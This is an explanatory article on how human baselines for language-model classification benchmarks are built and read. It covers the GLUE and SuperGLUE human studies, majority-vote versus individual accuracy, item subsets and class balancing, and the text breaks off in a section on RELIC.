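# Small human baselines for language-model classification benchmarks: choosing items, recruiting people and interpreting human accuracy

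## What a human baseline is and how one is made

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on a benchmark's items under specified conditions. Researchers compare it with language models' scores on the same benchmark to judge whether a model does the task worse than people, about as well, or better. Many baselines are small. A few people answer part of the test, and researchers then treat their score as "human performance" in later comparisons.

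*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and metrics, which a research community typically chooses as a common way to compare models. Each item in the test data pairs an input with the desired output. In a classification benchmark, that output is one label from a short fixed list, such as "yes" or "no". The answer key is the set of labels that the benchmark counts as correct, and accuracy is the share of answers that match it.

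In the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a person or model has to label sentences such as "Usually, any lion is majestic" as acceptable or unacceptable English. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman collected the corpus's 10,657 sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles for *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). The key gives the label "unacceptable" for the lion sentence, which was the judgement of the linguist who published it.

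The chance level is the score expected from guessing under the scoring rule in use. It is 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three. But 70.5% of the sentences in CoLA are acceptable, so answering "acceptable" every time scores about 70%. Warstadt and his co-authors therefore also used the Matthews correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for uninformed guessing, however uneven the labels are.

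An accuracy of 80% therefore means little alone. On CoLA it is about ten points better than the blind strategy. CoLA is one of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets in *GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Nangia and Bowman (2019) later tested people on all nine in *Human vs. Muppet*. People scored 97.8% at telling positive from negative sentences in film reviews, so a model at 80% would be doing badly. They scored 80.4% at deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same, so a model at 80% would be about level with them.

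### Three uses of a baseline

A baseline can show that people are able to do the task at all. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive environments rather than classification, used one for this purpose. Ten people attempted each environment, and the developers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them, working independently, solved it completely on first sight. The other eight could all fail without ruling it out. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the harder successor to GLUE, likewise dropped candidate tasks that people could not do without long training.

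A baseline can also provide a reference point for interpreting scores. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of a score of 10%, which could be strong or poor depending on what people score. It adds that these baselines should be statistically robust. Models can score above this reference point. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 embedding models (models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings), and people came fourth overall.

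One set of human answers can both check that the items are intelligible and set a target for models. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), which presents a Slovene benchmark of 300 items on implied meaning, collected at least six answers per item for these two purposes and found a human accuracy of about 0.85.

The most demanding use of a human baseline is to support a claim that a model equals or beats people. In *PRiME* (2025), a set of tasks on language about mental health, the best model's accuracy of 0.96 on one task matched a human baseline produced by two master's students in computer science. Two people are enough to show that a task is possible, but they are very weak evidence about people in general. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, complained that researchers often estimate human baselines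 "naively or vaguely" and then announce that a system is superhuman. They granted that, without properly matched experiments, nobody could claim that people were still ahead either.

### How Nangia and Bowman made the GLUE baseline

Nangia and Bowman wanted to know how much further models could improve on GLUE, since they had gone from an average score of 70.0 to 83.9 in about a year. Earlier researchers had published human scores for some of the nine tasks but had collected them in different ways, whereas Nangia and Bowman used one method for all nine.

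They drew 500 items at random from each task's test set, except for WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles, where they used 145 of the 147 available items and lost the other two to a data preparation error. They used the test set rather than the development set, which researchers use while building a model, because the two sets differ in kind for some tasks and because the models' public scores come from the test set.

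The participants were crowdworkers, people who do short online jobs for pay, on a platform called Hybrid. For each task, workers read brief instructions and answered 20 practice items, five to a page, with a button at the bottom that revealed the correct labels. They had to get at least 65% right to go on to the main task. Nangia and Bowman deliberately set this threshold low. Workers could check the correct labels and then change their answers, so the practice round could encourage some effort but could not reliably separate good workers from bad. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for the practice round and $17 an hour for the main task.

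The instructions put each task in everyday terms. For CoLA, the workers judged whether the speaker of a sentence was a native speaker of English, based on the sentence's fluency and not its topic. For WNLI, the researchers explained on NYU's *wnli faq*, a page of answers to workers' questions, that "incorrect" was the more common label, and they advised workers whose answers came out balanced to reconsider how they were judging. The two labels are equally common in WNLI's training examples, but 65% of the test items have the negative label, so the workers had information that a model could not learn from its training examples.

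Five workers labelled each item, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. MNLI has three possible labels, and about 2% of its items ended in a tie. Nangia and Bowman broke these ties by choosing the tied label that was more frequent in the development set. For STS-B, the only GLUE task that asks for a rating instead of a label, they averaged the five ratings. They then sent the pooled answers privately to the GLUE organisers for scoring, because the public leaderboard could not score part of a test set.

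The table gives the results, with all measures multiplied by 100. BigBird, a variant of the language model BERT, had the best GLUE score on 24 May 2019. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" items that get a "yes" answer. GLUE gives all nine tasks equal weight, after averaging the two measures for any task that has two.

| Task | Question | Measure | People | BigBird | People, items where all five agreed |
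|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | Matthews correlation | 66.4 | 65.4 | 83.6 |
| SST-2 | Is the film-review sentence positive? | accuracy | 97.8 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | accuracy / F1 | 80.8 / 86.3 | 88.2 / 91.1 | 90.2 / 93.6 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | two correlations | 92.7 / 92.6 | 89.5 / 89.0 | 98.9 / 94.7 |
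| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | accuracy / F1 | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.6 / 72.7 | 89.4 / 74.1 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | accuracy, familiar / new genres | 92.0 / 92.8 | 87.9 / 87.4 | 98.5 / 99.2 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | accuracy | 91.2 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | accuracy | 93.6 | 85.1 | 97.4 |
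| WNLI | Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | accuracy | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.5 |
| Average | | | 87.1 | 83.9 | 93.7 |

People led BigBird by 3.2 points on average and scored higher on six of the nine tasks. The average lead depends on WNLI, where BigBird scored 65.1, the score a system gets by always giving the more common label. No system on the leaderboard had done better on that task. Without WNLI, the averages over the other eight tasks are about 85.9 for people and 86.2 for BigBird.

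### Lost tasks, unanimous items and expert judges

The models scored higher than people on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. BigBird's QNLI score is from a slightly revised test set, but plain BERT also scored higher than people on the original, with 92.7. The gap was largest on QQP, at 13.2 points of F1, and Nangia and Bowman doubted that it had much to do with understanding questions. They could not write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, and they had no access to the material its creators had used.

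Their sample of QQP items shows the difficulty. The answer key lists "How do you prepare for a job interview?" as equivalent to a question about preparing for a first job interview. But it lists a question about which European countries offer Indian citizens mostly free university education as different in meaning from one about which countries offer Indian students free education. In both pairs one question is narrower than the other, and it is hard to state a rule that would make only the first pair equivalent.

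A model can learn such labelling habits from examples. The QQP training set has 364,000 pairs, while each worker saw only 20 practice examples. Nangia and Bowman tested this explanation by training BERT on less data. With 1,000 examples per task, BERT scored below the people on all three tasks where models had outperformed them. This result fits the view that the models' advantage came largely from seeing many labelled examples, though 1,000 is still 50 times as many as the workers saw.

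The human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7 when Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers gave the same answer. Requiring unanimity removes items that the instructions didn't clearly cover and items that people found hard. To separate the two effects, they scored BERT on the same items. BERT had learned from the full training data, so vague instructions should affect it much less, and its average rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. The difference suggests that imprecise instructions had lowered the human average by several points.

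Because the workers' own answers determined which items were kept, the selection favours people, and the figure of 93.7 is not a second estimate of how well people do on GLUE. Even on these items, people were less accurate than BERT on QQP, at 89.4 against 92.5. On about one in ten of the retained QQP pairs, all five workers gave the same answer and it differed from the key, so either all five were wrong or the label was.

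Who the people are also seems to matter. For CoLA there was an earlier human figure from Warstadt and colleagues, who had asked five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers of English, to judge 200 sentences. The students' majority vote agreed with the key on 87% of them, which gave a Matthews correlation of 71.3 on the scale of the table. The crowdworkers had 66.4, or 4.9 points less. (These are points of correlation and not percentage points of accuracy.)

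Nangia and Bowman attributed the gap to expertise, and took it as a sign that their whole baseline was a conservative estimate. That is plausible, since linguists made both the sentences and the answer key. But the students judged sentences from the development sets, while the workers judged sentences from the test set. The workers were also asked a different question, about whether a native speaker was talking. We therefore can't tell from these two studies how much of the 4.9-point gap is due to expertise.

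Models passed the GLUE human baseline almost immediately. Wang and colleagues reported in the SuperGLUE paper that by early July 2019 the best average was 88.4 and new methods had raised machine accuracy on WNLI to 90.4%. This removed most of the lead that WNLI had given people. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the leaderboard from 1 January 2022, when the best average was 91.3. By then the best model on each task scored above the human figure, except on the half of MNLI drawn from new genres, where the best model scored 92.4 and people 92.8. Zhong and colleagues highlighted that their model was the first to exceed people on film-review sentiment, with 97.9% against 97.8%. The human figure for that task comes from 500 sentences, so one sentence is worth 0.2 points, twice the model's margin.

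## Deciding which human accuracy to report

One set of human answers can yield several accuracies. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a Danish language technology conference to label six items from Word-in-Context (WiC), a SuperGLUE task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. About 52% of all their answers matched the answer key. The majority vote matched it on three of the six items, or 50%. Each item had at least one correct answer, so counting an item as correct if anyone got it right gives 100%. A paper could call any of these "human accuracy". It could also report the best participant's score, but readers can't calculate that from the vote counts Declerck and colleagues printed, because the counts don't show how each person answered.

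The table lists the main options. A run is one pass of a model through the items. A model's answers can change from run to run because most language models generate text partly at random.

| Human figure | What it measures | Matching figure for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | How often one person from the group is right | One run, or the average score of several runs |
| Majority vote | How often the group's pooled answer is right | A majority vote over the same number of runs or models |
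| Best performer | How well the strongest member of the group does | The best of several models, with both winners picked on other items |
| Chosen percentile | How well somebody at that rank does | The same percentile over the same number of runs |
| Items solved by at least one person | Whether the items are within anybody's reach | Items solved in at least one of the same number of runs |

The average accuracy of individual people is the right figure for the claim that a model does a task about as well as a person. Majority-vote accuracy is appropriate when the claim is that a model can replace a group whose votes are combined. If a company pays five people to label each document and keeps the majority label, a model replacing them has to match the accuracy of the vote, even if the model answers only once.

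### One person and one run

*From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* reports two figures for human accuracy on its Slovene benchmark of implied meaning. The researchers sent volunteers 50 randomly chosen items each, and 57 people replied. Their scores averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between people. The researchers then combined the replies into six sets, each with one answer to every item. These sets averaged 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

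The second figure, which the paper calls aggregated, is based on sets of individual answers from different people, not on majority votes. A set's expected accuracy is therefore still that of an individual. But scores vary less between sets than between volunteers, because each set covers 240 test items and many people, while one volunteer's score depends on 50 items and on who that volunteer is.

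The researchers ran each model three times and averaged the scores, and this average is the right score to compare with either human figure. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of a typical run, but it doesn't give the model an advantage over one person. A vote over the three runs would be a different system, and the right comparison would be a panel of three people. GPT-5 scored 0.81 with Slovene prompts and 0.82 with English ones, and GPT-5-chat reached 0.83 in English, so the best models were within a few points of an average Slovene volunteer.

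*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) also compares the model with the average individual, for cases where no reliable answer key exists. Its method calculates an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, using the annotators' pooled labels as the reference for the model. The model passes if its lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound by enough to allow for sampling error. A model that passes is more accurate than the average annotator, but it may still be less accurate than the best annotator or the annotators' combined vote.

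### What a majority vote adds

Suppose that five people are each right 80% of the time and that they err independently, so that one person's mistake on an item makes nobody else's more likely. The vote is right when at least three of them are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205 (there are ten ways to choose the three)
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

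These add up to 0.94, so the panel's vote is right 94% of the time, although no member is better than 80%. In the long run, a model with 87% accuracy would beat every member but score seven points below the panel's vote.

The same calculation for five people with the Slovene volunteers' accuracy of 0.84 gives 0.97. If that figure had been reported as human accuracy, GPT-5 would have looked about 15 points worse than people instead of roughly level with them.

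Independence is a strong assumption, though. Some items are misleading and some labels are doubtful, so people tend to get the same items wrong. Suppose that each of the five people is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the items and 35% of the time on the rest. Their individual average is still 80%. The majority vote is right on nearly all of the easier items but on only 24% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 81% and almost all of the gain from voting is lost.

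Voting lowers accuracy on any two-choice item where people are more likely to be wrong than right. In the Copenhagen experiment, 18 of the 25 people thought that "picture" meant the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself or his world". The answer key says the meanings differ, so the seven people who agreed with it raise the individual average, but the majority answer is still wrong. The majority was wrong on three of the six items, which is why the vote scored slightly below the individual average. The Slovene volunteers may have had a similar problem with items where the speaker's manner of expression carried the hidden meaning. They scored only 0.68 as individuals on those items, so a real vote among them might have fallen well short of 0.97.

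Models also gain accuracy from voting, but their overlapping errors limit the gain. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), a study of medical question answering, the three best single models had average accuracies of 0.777, 0.762 and 0.710. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would score about 0.84. The best combination of models in the study scored 0.789 by voting, about one percentage point above the best single model.

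*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the effects of pooling human labels and pooling model labels. Three human coders and several models labeled the same texts, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Replacing single coders with the coders' majority vote raised agreement between models and people by 0.08 on average. Replacing single models with a vote of the models raised it by 0.07. These gains are in agreement rather than accuracy, but they are about the same size. Pooling only the people therefore gives them a benefit that the model could also have had, so the simplest rule is to pool both or neither.

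For the GLUE human baseline, Nangia and Bowman compared the vote of five people with the output of single systems. A model that scored higher than the baseline therefore beat a panel, and voting may explain some of the people's lead on tasks where they scored higher.

### Mixed methods in SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE reports one human score for each task. Declerck and colleagues traced where each score came from and found that the scores do not all mean the same thing.

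WiC's creators calculated its human score of 80% by averaging the scores of four people, who each labelled 100 items and scored between 79% and 82%. The human score for MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, comes from a majority vote of four people. For RTE, which SuperGLUE kept from GLUE, the human score comes from the five-person vote in the GLUE study. Wang and colleagues also used five-person votes for the tasks they tested themselves. SuperGLUE's overall human score of 89.8 therefore averages individual scores together with scores from group votes.

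This affects how to interpret the results. When Declerck and his co-authors compared people with the five best systems on the leaderboard, people were ahead on four of ten tasks. On three of these, the human figure was the accuracy of a five-person vote. The average individual led only on WiC, by 80.0 to 77.7. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the best of the five systems scored 92.4 against 89.0 for a panel of five. If the samples were comparable, that would be a stronger result than beating one person.

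However, people answered only 100 of the 3,245 BoolQ test items, or 3%, while the systems answered all of them. Each item counts for one percentage point of the human score, so the system's lead equals between three and four items in the human sample. People answered the whole test set for only three of the ten tasks.

Pay also varied. Wang and colleagues paid an average of $23.75 an hour. For ReCoRD, a task about filling in a missing name in a news story, the rate was $3.60, and Declerck and his co-authors could find no rate for MultiRC. They suggested that low pay could be one reason systems were so far ahead of people on ReCoRD. That is reasonable, but they had no data from the same task at two rates of pay, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

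They found a similar change of method in SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark in which people mark the answer in a passage. SQuAD's developers scored one person's answer against the others' answers for the first version, but used a majority vote for the second. We therefore cannot tell from the human scores whether the second version was harder for people.

Declerck and his co-authors recommended that benchmark creators publish every individual answer, the number of people per item and how they combined the answers. This takes little effort, and it lets later researchers calculate whichever human accuracy figure matches the way they ran their model. Researchers cannot calculate average individual accuracy from the majority vote alone.

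### Best performers and high percentiles

When a study has few people and few items, the best participant's score may reflect luck rather than ability. Some researchers prefer to report that score because they think a low score may come from boredom, while a high one must come from ability. Suppose, however, that five people guess at random on nine two-choice items. Each person's expected score is 50%, but the highest of the five scores averages 6.2 out of nine, or 69%. In more than a third of such studies, the best guesser gets at least seven right.

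Reporting the best person's score overstates accuracy even when people have real skill. If five people all have a true accuracy of 80% and answer 100 items each, the best of their five scores will average between 84% and 85%. More items reduce this inflation and more people increase it. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the best person on one group of items and reporting that person's score on another. A guesser who scored best on the first group would then average 50% on the second.

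The same care is necessary with models. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) compared a vote of eleven models with each model alone on several text classification datasets. The vote ranked in the top three on one dataset and fourth on another, so some single models beat it. But the researchers pointed out that it is hard to predict which model will be best. Choosing the winner after seeing the test scores gives the same advantage as choosing the best of five guessers.

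Reporting a high percentile is a milder version of the same choice. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* for AutumnBench, a set of 129 problems in small grid worlds. Players explore a world to discover its rules, then use them, for example to choose which of six pictures completes a hidden part of the grid. The researchers recruited 517 people online, gave them five problems each and collected 20 attempts at every problem. Scores varied widely, which the researchers attributed largely to differences in effort. So for each problem they took the 80th percentile of the 20 scores and described the result as representing "the average engaged human". This composite scored 90.2%, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 39.9% with one run per problem.

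This composite gets full marks on a problem with only right and wrong answers if at least five of 20 attempts are correct. If every participant had a 40% chance of solving each such problem, the composite would score around 95%. If 20 people guessed among six pictures, each would get about 17% of problems right, but the composite would earn full marks on about 23%. These are worked examples, not estimates of how the participants did, but they show that a composite score of 90.2% is compatible with a much lower average participant score.

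The description is also doubtful. The 80th percentile would be the score of the median engaged person if 60% of the attempts came from people who were not really trying and those attempts all scored below the rest. Warrier and her colleagues had already removed people who failed attention and comprehension checks, so a share that high would be surprising.

The models ran only once per problem, so their scores are not comparable to the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts. A fair comparison would use the 80th percentile of 20 model runs per problem, which the researchers ruled out because of cost. In principle, this could raise a model's score enormously. A model with a 40% chance on every right-or-wrong problem would also rise to around 95%. Opus 4.6 would probably gain much less, because its successes were not spread evenly. Every model, including Opus 4.6, scored zero in 12 of the 43 grid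 worlds. People may well be far ahead on AutumnBench, but the 50-point gap probably overstates a typical participant's lead. Comparing the average of the 20 human attempts with the same single model runs would measure that lead better.

### Items that at least one person solves

The gap between an average and a composite is clearest on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. The solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and draws the result of applying it to a new grid. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave ARC's 800 public puzzles to 1,729 online workers, most of whom received five each. About ten people tried each of the 400 puzzles in the evaluation set, the harder half.

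| Attempts allowed | Average individual | Puzzles solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The "human accuracy" of the same people can therefore be anywhere from 48% to 99%. The average is also uncertain because 242 of the 946 people in this half of the study left before finishing. The average for three attempts was 55.9% when LeGris and his co-authors counted the missing results as failures and 68.9% when they counted them as successes.

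LeGris and colleagues took their averages to show how a paid worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk typically does at that rate of pay, rather than as a fixed measure of human ability. They thought different pay, more time pressure or a broader population might have changed the averages. They considered the second column more durable because it measures whether people can solve the puzzles at all.

The 98.8% figure supports that conclusion, but it is the share of puzzles solved by at least one of about ten people, not any one person's score. The researchers expected it to rise with a larger pool. About a third of the participants in the evaluation half solved every puzzle they tried, and about a sixth solved none. A paper that reports the share of items solved by anyone should therefore also report how many people tried each item.

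Such a pool benefits partly from knowledge that only a few of its members have. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 analogy tasks, had six participants. They averaged 69%, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two of them. One of the remaining tasks involved Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one participant knew the law, and that person solved the task.

Sometimes the pooled figure reflects how the items were selected and does not measure human accuracy. For the second version of ARC, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 13,405 human attempts at candidate test cases, of which 62% succeeded. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the finished benchmark was solved by at least two people. The developers had selected the tasks after testing them on people, so the pooled figure of 100% is a result of that selection. It is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but it does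 not show that a model scoring 80% is 20 points worse than people.

Counting the items that at least one person solves works for ARC because people rarely draw a correct grid by luck, but it doesn't work for classification, where guesses are often right. If five people guess between two labels, at least one of them will be right on about 97% of items. Requiring two correct answers helps little, since five guessers still pass on 81% of items and ten guessers on 99%. A claim that people can do the items in a two-choice benchmark needs an average or majority-vote accuracy that is clearly above chance.

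## Choosing the items and balancing the classes

Most benchmarks are too long for people to answer in full, so researchers have to choose a subset. They can generalize the human score to the whole benchmark if they draw the subset at random, but only to hard items if they pick hard ones.

To draw a random subset, researchers remove duplicates, number the remaining items and let a program pick the required number without repeats. They should publish the list of chosen items. They should keep items that look odd, because the full benchmark contains odd items too. The human score is then an unbiased estimate of what the same people would score on the full benchmark. It would be right on average over many draws, although any single draw may be too easy or too hard.

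The size of this error depends mostly on how many items people answer, and very little on what share of the benchmark those items make up. If somebody would get a proportion p of all N items right, and answers k of them, the standard deviation of their score from draw to draw is

√[ p(1 − p)/k × (N − k)/(N − 1) ]

If a person would score 80% on the full set of 3,245 BoolQ test items, their score on a random sample of 100 has a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. If the test set were ten times as large, the standard deviation would be 4.0 points.

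Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, measured such errors using models on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, a model's score on a random 10% of the items differed from its full score by 3.2 points on average, and its score on 2% differed by 7.4 points. Most draws gave small errors, but a few gave much larger ones. Models tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually easy draw raises all their scores, and testing more models does not average out the error. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that researchers normally fix one subset and reuse it, so they depend on how good that draw is.

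Ling and his co-authors reduced the risk by drawing many random subsets and running a few cheap models on a larger pool of items. They kept the subset on which the models' scores were closest to their scores on the pool. For subsets with 10% of the items, this cut the average error on text benchmarks from 3.2 to 2.7 points. Researchers making a human baseline often have model answers for every item already, so they can run the same check with little extra work. But the check only makes the subset typical for models, so it helps with the human score only to the extent that people and models find the same items hard.

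### Scoring models on the items people saw

Researchers should rescore every model on exactly the items that people answered. An easy subset then raises both scores, and much of the error cancels when they are compared. If the models are scored on the whole benchmark instead, only the human score is raised, and the gap between people and models is wrong by the full amount of the error.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The task was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment was plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or a reference to one specific person. Hartmann tested 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups on 174 comments, but each person saw only 48 of them. The most accurate person, a linguistics student, scored 95.7%. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5% on the full set, so the student seemed to lead by 1.2 points.

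Hartmann then rescored models on the student's own items. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest among the models, at 89.9%, 5.8 points below the student. One version of GPT-5, which could request the surrounding Reddit thread, fell from 93.1% on the full benchmark to 87.0% on this subset. Another, which had the link to the thread from the start, fell only from 89.7% to 89.1%. Their ranking reversed, so no standard correction would turn a full-benchmark score into a subset score.

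Hartmann concluded that no model had beaten the student, but the list of rescored models does not include Kimi K3, whose score on the student's items would settle this. The margins are also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 46 scored items, on which the student made two mistakes and the better GPT-5 version made five. The student was also the best of 73 people, so some of that lead is probably luck.

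### Stratified subsets and hard subsets

Stratified sampling divides the benchmark into groups (strata), such as classes, topics or levels of difficulty, and draws a set number of items at random from each. This guarantees that small groups appear in the subset and allows a separate score for each group.

To estimate the score on the full benchmark, researchers have to weight the score on each group of items by that group's share of the benchmark. Suppose that 80% of the items are about everyday topics and 20% are about law, and that people answer 50 of each. If they get 95% of the everyday items and 60% of the legal ones right, their raw score is 77.5%. The estimate for the full benchmark is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%.

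If researchers select only hard items, weighting cannot make the subset represent the whole benchmark, because the easier items had no chance of selection. Such a subset is useful for studying hard cases, but it matters whether the items were hard for people or for a particular model. If researchers keep only the items that one model got wrong, that model scores zero on the subset, while people may do as well as they would on the full benchmark. The gap would then result from the selection and could not be used to compare people with the model on the rest of the benchmark.

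A milder form of this is common in benchmark construction. For two tasks in *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed every question that three chosen models had all answered correctly. This kept the tasks challenging for models, but it also biased any later comparison between models and people on those tasks in people's favour.

Researchers can also pick items that separate strong models from weak ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes ways to do this using a statistical model of each item's difficulty. The procedure first discards items that nearly all models answer alike, so raw accuracy on the remaining items does not estimate accuracy on the full benchmark. Items that separate models also may not separate people. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared two such selection rules with random draws, and neither was reliably better at recovering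 the models' full-benchmark ranking at any subset size. For most small human baselines, a random draw within each class is the better choice.

### How AwarenessBench went from 14,381 items to 153

AwarenessBench covers 15 abilities in four areas: metacognition (judging one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Li and his co-authors wanted 36 people to take a version short enough to finish in five hours.

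They defined an item's difficulty by how badly the models did on it. Within each ability, they sorted the items by difficulty, divided them into three to ten bands, and sampled from every band, taking at least ten items per ability. Several subsets met these conditions, so they chose the one on which the models' scores correlated best with their scores on the full benchmark.

Three people then took a pilot version, and all three got everything right on two tasks: recognising their own writing and spotting requests for misuse. Li and his co-authors dropped both from the human test and gave every human group a score of 100% on them. They also left out two tasks that made no sense for people, such as questions about the limits of being a piece of software. The final test had 153 items covering 11 abilities.

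The subset was easier for models than the full benchmark. Across the same 11 abilities, 17 of the 18 models scored higher on it, and their average rose from 49.2 to 54.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 12.9 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.1, which gained 0.5. The selection rule allowed this because it relied on correlation, which shows whether high scorers stay high but would not change if every model gained five points. The correlation of 0.87 that Li and his co-authors reported is therefore compatible with a subset that is too easy. A rule that also matched the average score would have been safer. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) found that several detectors of machine-written text also scored slightly higher on a compact subset, probably because of the items it contained.

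Li and his co-authors compared people with the models' scores on the subset, and this choice affected the result. The best model scored 66.8 on the subset, and the best human group, the engineers, scored 66.7. On the full benchmark, which also includes the two tasks that made no sense for people, the best model scored 66.1, which would have put it behind the engineers. Both gaps are small. Only ten of the 153 items test planning, and one more correct answer among them would raise a model's overall score by about 0.6 points.

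The assumed scores of 100% matter more. Self-awareness has only two tasks left after two were removed, and one of them is recognising one's own writing. If the human scores follow the benchmark's usual formula, half of each group's self-awareness score is an assumption based on three pilot participants. The paper's largest human lead is on self-awareness, so that result needs caution. Keeping a few items from each of the easy tasks would have been better, because it would have taken little time and given a measured score.

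### Why balance the classes

Many classification benchmarks have one class that matters more and is rarer, such as toxic comments or false claims. Items in that class are positives and all others are negatives. Four terms describe the results:

- *Prevalence* is the share of items that are positive.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of positive items that a person or model calls positive.
- *Specificity* is the share of negative items that a person or model calls negative.
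- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. With more than two classes, it is the average of the accuracies within each class.

Always giving the same answer produces a balanced accuracy of 50% on a two-class task, whatever the prevalence.

If positives are rare in a benchmark, a small random subset will contain very few of them. At 10% prevalence, 100 random items hold about ten positives, and an unlucky draw may hold only five. If people find seven out of ten, their measured sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so they could be missing most positives or finding nearly all of them.

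If researchers instead draw 50 positives and 50 negatives, and people find 35 of the positives, the estimate is still 70% but the interval is much narrower, at 56–81%. Specificity becomes only a little less certain. With 50 negatives instead of 90, the interval for a specificity of 90% widens from 82–95% to 79–96%.

### What a balanced score hides

On a balanced subset, ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and very different patterns of performance can produce the same score. Suppose a person has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, while a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The table compares them with always answering "no". Its last two columns assume 1,000 items at 10% prevalence.

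| | Accuracy, balanced set | Accuracy, 10% prevalence | Positives found, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 88% | 70 | 90 |
| Model | 80% | 72% | 90 | 270 |
| Always "no" | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

A paper that reported only the balanced score would conclude that the model is as good as people. At the natural prevalence, the model is 16 points less accurate than the person and raises three times as many false alarms, but it misses 10 positives while the person misses 30. Which of them is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Accuracy at natural prevalence does not settle this either, since the blind strategy is more accurate than both.

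Reweighting converts a balanced result to any other prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

For the person this is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 90 = 88%. Researchers get the same answer by weighting each item by its class's natural share divided by that class's share of the subset. Here each positive counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each negative counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The reweighted figure is slightly less precise than accuracy on a random subset of the same size. With 100 items, its standard deviation in this example is 3.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the random subset.

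Hartmann used this method in the study of "they". The 174 comments contained the three uses in roughly equal numbers, but plural "they" is by far the most common in practice. Hartmann took the natural frequencies from 1,116 comments labelled in earlier work. With these frequencies, the average for the better half of the human participants rose from 78.5% to 92.3%, and the best model's accuracy rose from 94.5% to 98.6%. The model's lead shrank from 16 points to about six, mainly because plural uses are easy for both people and the model. Researchers who care about the new and rare uses would learn more from the scores for each class, since the best model did worst on uses that referred to a specific person.

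Reweighting works only if two conditions hold. First, the items within each class must be a fair sample of that class, and they aren't if researchers chose the positives for being clear or difficult. Hartmann excluded fully ambiguous comments, for example, so the projected figures apply only to comments with a clear answer. Second, sensitivity and specificity must stay the same when the prevalence changes. This is a reasonable assumption for a model given each item in a separate prompt, because its answers can't depend on how common each class is in the test set. People see the items one after another and may adjust their answers to how often each class appears.

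### Discrimination and leaning

*RELIC* (2025) shows how strongly models can lean towards one answer. Petty, Hu and colleagues gave eight models a set of grammar rules and a string of symbols, and asked whether the rules could produce the string. They did not tell the models how many of the strings could be produced and how many could not, so they reported class-balanced accuracy, which penalises a model for favouring one answer.

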